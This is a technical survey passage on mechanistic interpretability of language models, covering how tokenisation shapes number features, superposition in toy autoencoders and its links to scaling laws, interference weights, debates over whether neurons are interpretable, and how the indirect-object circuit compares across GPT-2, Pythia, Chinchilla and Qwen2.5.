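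To test the effect of tokenisation more directly, the researchers trained models on six-digit sums with two tokenisers. With three digits per token, the model learned the usual periods. With up to six digits per token, so that most numbers were single tokens, it learned neither the spikes nor the usable structure. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, but the second tokeniser needs a far larger vocabulary, in which each number appears less often, and this may explain some of the difference.

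Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned periods 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 learned no usable structure. They explain this difference by the factors of the base. A remainder modulo 10 can be split into independent remainders modulo 2 and 5, and one modulo 15 into remainders modulo 3 and 5, but one modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is not a product of smaller numbers that share no common divisor. The periods in language models therefore reflect how people write numbers, not anything special about base 10 to transformers.

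Tokenisation also affects which digits a feature can describe. A period-2 feature indicates whether the last digit in a token is odd or even, so it can describe every digit if each has its own token, but only the third if a token holds three digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in the multiplication errors of Qwen3.5-2B, which uses one token per digit. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, which puts up to three digits in a token, the rate was 45.2%.

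But one token per digit is not enough to produce the effect. Gemma 4 E2B, a model of similar size from Google, also splits numbers into single digits, and its rate was 44.0%. Putting spaces between the digits, so that Llama processed them separately, did not reproduce the effect either. Both models got fewer than 30% of the products right, so many of their errors may have been close to guesses. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers. They propose activation patching as the next step, which could show whether Qwen uses a period-2 feature when it multiplies.

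## Superposition in small autoencoders and in language models

Some language models represent numbers as a helix that takes up about nine of the thousands of dimensions in the residual stream. A model also has to represent names, places, grammar, programming languages and much else, and there may be far more of these features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so each feature interferes slightly with the others.

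*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of superposition in a trained network. The network is a small autoencoder, not a transformer, and it learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The input is synthetic data instead of text. The network has still shaped how researchers study transformers, and in late 2026 several of them began to argue about how well it describes real ones.

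### Two features in one dimension

The autoencoder's input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assign to feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$.

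The simplest case has two features and one dimension. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, the compressed value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0 and 0.8. Both results are correct. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and both outputs are 0. The ReLU is essential because without it, feature 1 alone would also produce an output of −0.8 for feature 2.

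If two features are each active 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are active on one input in 10,000, compared with one in four if each is active half the time. The network could instead give feature 1 the whole dimension and always output the average value for feature 2. For two equally important features that are each active with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $p^2/3$ if they share the dimension and $p/3 - p^2/4$ if the network drops feature 2.

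| Each feature active | Both active | Error if they share | Error if feature 2 is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Always | Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing dimensions reduces the error about a hundredfold for rare features. It hardly helps for features that are active 50% of the time, and it makes the error four times larger for features that are always active.

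Larger versions of the autoencoder behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with five features and two dimensions represents only the two most important features when all five are often active. When all five are rarely active, it represents all of them, in a pentagon. As the researchers varied how rare and how important a feature was, the network switched abruptly between not representing it, representing it in shared dimensions and giving it a dimension of its own. With hundreds of equally important features, the directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

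### How text differs from the toy's data

At least three of the toy model's assumptions don't hold for text. The features of text are not independent, because a passage about cooking is likely to mention both ovens and butter. Nobody can list these features, let alone assign their importance in advance. And a language model is trained only to predict the next token, not to reproduce its features, so it can discard a feature that doesn't help and may need another only in certain contexts.

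The effects of correlation are the best studied. Elhage and colleagues trained some autoencoders on features that always appeared together. These networks tended to put such features at right angles, so that the features did not interfere. If there wasn't enough room, the networks placed them close together, and if there was even less, they merged each pair into a single direction representing its sum. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposing directions, like the 1 and −1 above.

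Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a more extreme case with two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets were never active together. The overlaps between features from different sets varied more than those within a set and included some very large negative values. This makes sense because interference between two features does little harm if they never occur together.

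If language models behave similarly, features that occur in the same kind of text will interfere with each other less than features that don't. A researcher who studies a model using text on a single topic might then see almost no superposition, even though the model as a whole has plenty. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility as a reason simple methods might work on narrow sets of inputs.

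### Superposition and scaling laws

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tries to connect the toy model to large models through neural scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. In its version of the toy model, the $i$-th most common feature appeared with frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay made the network drop most of the features, while negative weight decay, which pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, made it represent all of them.

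When superposition was weak, the loss came from features the network had left out and fell roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, so the exponent depended on the data. The loss under strong superposition came from overlaps between features. If many vectors spread out as evenly as possible in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is about $1/m$, so the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

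Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the residual stream. They also fitted the models' losses to

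$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on size. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy's prediction of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The agreement on overlaps does not show that training arranged the tokens as it arranged the toy's features, because random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Some superposition of tokens is also unavoidable, since 50,000 token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in a few thousand dimensions.

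The loss exponent is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues accept that the transformer layers add their own loss, which the autoencoder leaves out. They argue that this loss should fall at a similar rate, but they do not know its exact form. They also note that models above about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, so the toy model may be less informative about the largest production models. They varied the amount of superposition in the toy model but not in a language model. Varying it in a language model would be the most direct test of whether superposition causes the scaling law.

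### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition may explain such neurons, because a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues reproduced polysemantic neurons by adding a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer. Many neurons represented just one feature when features were active often, but more neurons represented several as features became rarer.

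Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise, of which the simplest is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one represented by the direction (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, yet the features are at right angles and do not outnumber the dimensions. The network might also represent features nonlinearly, or represent its input by combining parts in a way that does not break down into separate features.

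Researchers who accept the superposition hypothesis have mostly stopped studying neurons one at a time and instead train a second network to find the features. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations $a$ and reconstructs them from a longer list of values $f$, most of which should be zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

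$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pushes the autoencoder to use few values at a time. Each value in $f$ is a candidate feature, which the researcher interprets by looking at the texts that make it large. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Neither method can show whether a model uses superposition, because the researcher chooses how many features to allow. An autoencoder with more features than neurons will return more features than neurons whether or not the model uses that many.

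### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the example with two features, the matrix that links inputs to outputs is

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, which requires only the 1s on the diagonal. The −1s make each feature suppress the other's output, and they exist only because the two features share a dimension. Such connections are called interference weights. Someone who read the matrix as a circuit diagram would wrongly conclude that feature 1 inhibits feature 2 for some purpose.

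Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. One compares each weight with its value in an ideal network large enough to avoid superposition. Under the other, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

Olah and colleagues first put 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the toy model twice from different random seeds. The weights the task required were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that comparing networks could help distinguish the two kinds of weights, but the comparison requires knowing which features correspond. In a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit to learn, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones could not separate them. Anthropic researchers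 had earlier seen a similar overlap in a one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues present all of this as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Neither definition is practical for a large model. Anthropic's tools now extract tens of millions of features from one model. That allows for at least 100 trillion possible connections, and each would need a separate ablation to test. The evidence from production models is therefore indirect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

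### Interference in a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such evidence in a transformer small enough to test weight by weight. Their model has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. It learned next-token prediction from about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, then multiplied out the matrices along every path to get the direct connections between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. They call these connections virtual weights, and there are about 331 million of them, more than 100 times the original number of parameters.

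They gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ is the model's probability for each token, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large weight has a low score if it only promotes tokens that the rest of the model has already made very unlikely.

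Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove a weight, so it is positive for helpful weights and negative for harmful ones. Measuring helpfulness is a more direct test of interference, but it takes a lot of compute because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

The clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. The effect is small because other paths through the model outweigh it, and the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.

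A weight's size was sometimes a good guide to whether it mattered. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. But Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so a researcher cannot tell whether a particular connection matters from its size. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, although helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

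Pruning gave a sense of how much of the network was dispensable:

| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged performance. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these helped only slightly. Interference is therefore only one obstacle to reading the network, because removing every harmful weight would still leave tens of millions of helpful ones in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues think a better choice of features might reduce that number, but they have not found one.

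The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Both scores also take too much compute to calculate across a frontier model, and nobody has applied them to the unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The argument from an image network

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (October 2026) argues that the field misread its founding evidence, and that polysemantic neurons in the networks early interpretability researchers studied came mainly from architectural problems and weak tools. Cammarata co-wrote "Zoom In", which proposed the universality hypothesis and introduced many readers to superposition. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in models being easy to interpret. But Goodfire also built the method in *Understanding and steering Llama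 3* on sparse autoencoders, which it described there as the most successful tools of their kind, so his change of view does not simply defend an existing product.

Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied this network could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Since only the architecture changed, it probably caused the difference.

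He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron that responds to all cars, while a larger network would have several for different kinds of car. This is probably the strongest argument in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results.

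The essay also reinterprets the circuit that "Zoom In" used as its example of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that detect dogs. "Zoom In" proposed that the network had stored the car feature there for later layers to retrieve, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure this explanation requires.

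*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examines the image classifier AlexNet and finds that principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) give more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons do. This counts against neurons as the natural units of that network but does not support superposition, since principal components are at right angles to each other and cannot outnumber the neurons. Cammarata could also attribute the result to AlexNet's old architecture.

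Applying any of this evidence to language models requires further tests. A classifier trained on photographs differs from a language model in architecture, data and objective. Nobody has repeated the InceptionV1 experiment on a language model by retraining it with and without a suspected fault.

### Neuron tests on language models

The evidence from language models consists mostly of audits of finished networks. In 2023, the median neuron in an Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports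 similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, as Cammarata acknowledges. The model, tools and criteria also all differ from those of 2023, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Cammarata does give examples where better tools helped. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* but also seemed to have unrelated jobs, many of which turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The original tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

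Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake these uses for an arbitrary mixture.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner. In the toy model with weights of 1 and −1, the positive pole of the compressed value represents feature 1 and the negative pole represents feature 2, even though the two features share one dimension. The gated MLP neurons in current language models can take large values of either sign, so someone auditing them by pole would count this kind of superposition as clean. They would still detect a neuron that mixed many unrelated features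 on the same side.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published a month later with Cammarata as a co-author, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In one test, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected experts for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The neurons therefore have most of their effect when they are strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

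In another test, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does. For many of the texts that activate a neuron, they traced which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Grouping by use instead of by topic can show that two seemingly unrelated inputs serve the same purpose. Some neurons, however, were genuinely polysemantic.

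Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it could predict the neuron's behaviour:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best.
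- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because the description has to be good enough to substitute for the neuron. Distinguishing relevant passages from random text is much easier, since a rough idea of the topic may be enough. The results cover strong activations much better than weak ones, but the 2.9% rise in loss shows that the weak ones still matter a little.

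That 2.9% figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to hold the rise in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Both shares are well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's test. The result suggests that explaining a prediction neuron by neuron gets harder as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to describe, but it does not show that any individual neuron has several functions.

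Research from Anthropic supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

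All of these models have open weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can say whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to apply.

### The residual stream and the neurons

The best defense of superposition against Goodfire's essay comes from earlier work by Turner and colleagues. They found harmful connections on the direct path from input tokens to output tokens, which involves no MLP neurons and no sparse autoencoder. The features at both ends are the words and word pieces in the vocabulary, so a poor choice of features cannot explain the result. There are about 16.8 million possible connections between the 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, but the model has only about 2.1 million parameters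 to set them. It therefore cannot set each connection independently, and some, like the one from "IN" to "utions", end up large for no useful reason.

This is compatible with most neurons being easy to interpret. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much noise. She also cites a method for decomposing a model's parameters that found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more parts than neurons.

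The layer sizes of a production model make her position plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, or about 459,000, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, there would be about 112 neurons for each dimension, and many of their outputs would have to overlap. A researcher who multiplied out the weights between neurons in different layers could therefore find strong connections that the model never uses, much as Turner and colleagues did between tokens. With clean neurons, researchers would not need a sparse autoencoder to find the units of a circuit, but they would still need ablations or patching to find which connections matter.

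Goodfire's findings apply mainly to neurons, while the scaling-law results and the "utions" example concern the residual stream. These results conflict only if readers take superposition as a claim about the whole network, as the essay's title encourages them to do. Recent evidence from modes, simulations and outputs favours Goodfire's view of neurons in large language models, suggesting that arbitrary mixtures are uncommon. Nobody has offered a comparable reason to doubt that features overlap in the residual stream.

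A separate objection concerns the toy autoencoder's basic picture of a feature as a direction whose length indicates its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one. In the toy autoencoder, making a vector longer only makes the same feature stronger, and adding two vectors represents both features. Hewitt's results show that a language model can respond to a direction in ways that the autoencoder, with one matrix and one ReLU, cannot reproduce, but they do not show that models normally represent features this way, because he searched for vectors with these properties.

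## The same circuits in models of different size and attention design

The best-known circuit in a model trained on ordinary text comes from GPT-2 small. Researchers have since looked for it in larger GPT-2 models, the Pythia family and Qwen2.5. All these models learned to predict the next token in broad text, so comparing them avoids two of the usual differences between toy and large models, the toy models' narrow tasks and special objectives. The models still differ in size and attention design, and the families also differ in training text.

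### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which a model can find by ruling out the name that appears twice. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

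"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as part of it. It used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head passes to chosen later components while holding other heads fixed.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the preceding word was "John" |
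| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
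| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then help replace them |

In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Under the toy account, an induction head that attends to "went" would instead raise the logit of "went". Someone who knew only that account would find these heads easily but misdescribe what they do in the task.

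The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position. When Wang and colleagues patched in signals that reversed both, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than identity, since reversing only the position gave −0.99, while reversing only the identity gave 1.77.

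If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when all other heads were replaced by their averages. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether both respond alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads with a given role. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the 26 heads are not a complete account. The researchers also left the MLPs in place in all these tests. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first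 layer, and what they contribute is unclear.

### Backup heads and why ablation understates importance

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads made up much of the loss, and one of the negative name movers began to help. In the intact model, the name movers contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads, but this ablation alone would make them seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, had made GPT-2 robust to missing parts.

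Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation. A component that seems to switch on after an ablation may have been opposing the removed component all along. To test this, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal instead of just deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it does not favour either answer, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer often follows a straight line,

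$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the later component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone, although it still works the same way. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the researchers' intervention could reach ten heads. Seven fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not fit the pattern, so backup behaviour may have more than one cause. The researchers also tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These proportions do not describe whole models, because the researchers had picked components linked to words for truth and falsity.

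Under either explanation, ablation understates what a component does in the intact model. If one model compensates for ablation more than another, a head that does the same work in both can look less important in the model that compensates more.

### GPT-2 medium and a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the main steps of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers to GPT-2 small's 12. The clearest difference is in a negative mover head. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The one in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model choose the right name. Of all the heads in the model, it has the largest direct effect on the answer.

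They then tested whether the same heads serve another task, in which the model has to give the colour of one object from a description of several, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The most important 2% of heads for either task came to 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) were important for both. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question, replace the inhibition heads and the negative mover.

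GPT-2 medium always output one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

This is not a practical repair, because the researchers had to know the right answer to tell which colours were wrong. The rise in accuracy is also weak evidence, since the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks.

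Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. Only three of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. Overlap between the name and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the top heads for each task in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, so the function carried over better than the individual heads did. Comparing only the top ten heads also makes overlap less likely in a bigger model, because ten heads are 2.6% of the total in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8% in GPT-2 XL.

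### The algorithm and its heads in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, on the indirect-object task and three other simple tasks. They extracted circuits only from models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, because of the compute required, but did so at checkpoints throughout training.

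Name movers appeared after roughly two to eight billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it only about as fast as Pythia-160M.

Individual heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held steady. To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the influence on each step came from the expected heads. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the name movers' input from the S-inhibition heads with the effect of ablating their input from all earlier heads.

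These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not shift sharply when heads swapped roles. This is good evidence that the main steps transfer, but the shares are well below 100%, so the models may also use other routes that could differ between them. Pythia-160M, for instance, has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. In Pythia, heads that suppress repeated words help by lowering the wrong name's score. The negative mover head does the same in GPT-2 medium but not in GPT-2 small.

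Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs needed to preserve 80% of performance was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. But a larger model has more components overall, so its circuit can include more of them without taking up a larger share of the model.

Circuits can vary somewhat even between models of the same size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest set of heads that reliably switches the answer on the indirect-object task when patched from another prompt. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in each of five models that shared its architecture and differed from one another only in random seed. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of these five models needed two heads and others three, and one went from two to three and back during the second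 half of training. A difference of one head between a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that size affects the circuit.

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how the model picks a letter in multiple-choice questions, rather than the indirect-object circuit. On a standard test with four options, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 1B and 7B models scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. No study of those smaller models could have found the circuit for picking letters, because they could not do the task.

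The methods could be run at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that together made up 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The "correct letter" heads among them attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. Other heads collect information from the text of the right answer, which the correct letter heads use to identify it. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name "content gatherer" from these heads for the heads in GPT-2 medium that play a similar role.

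It was harder to say what the correct letter heads match on. The researchers hypothesized that they match on "the Nth item in a list". On ordinary questions, each head's queries and keys could be compressed to three dimensions without making the head less effective, which suggested a simple rule. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The hypothesis therefore explains part of what the heads do, mostly for the labels used in the original analysis. Some results from patching single components were also confusing, possibly because of backup behaviour.

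### Grouped-query attention

GPT-2 and Pythia give every attention head its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text, and sharing them saves memory. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ shared sets, each set serves $r = h/n$ heads, and head $i$ computes

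$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor.$$

Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads that share two sets of keys and values. Heads 0 to 5 use one set and heads 6 to 11 use the other. Heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens because each has its own queries.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design affects how concentrated a circuit is more than parameter count does. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification, induction and factual recall, ablating heads one at a time until a model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many ablations this took. The factual recall results use only facts that all three models in a family knew.

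| Model | Attention | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

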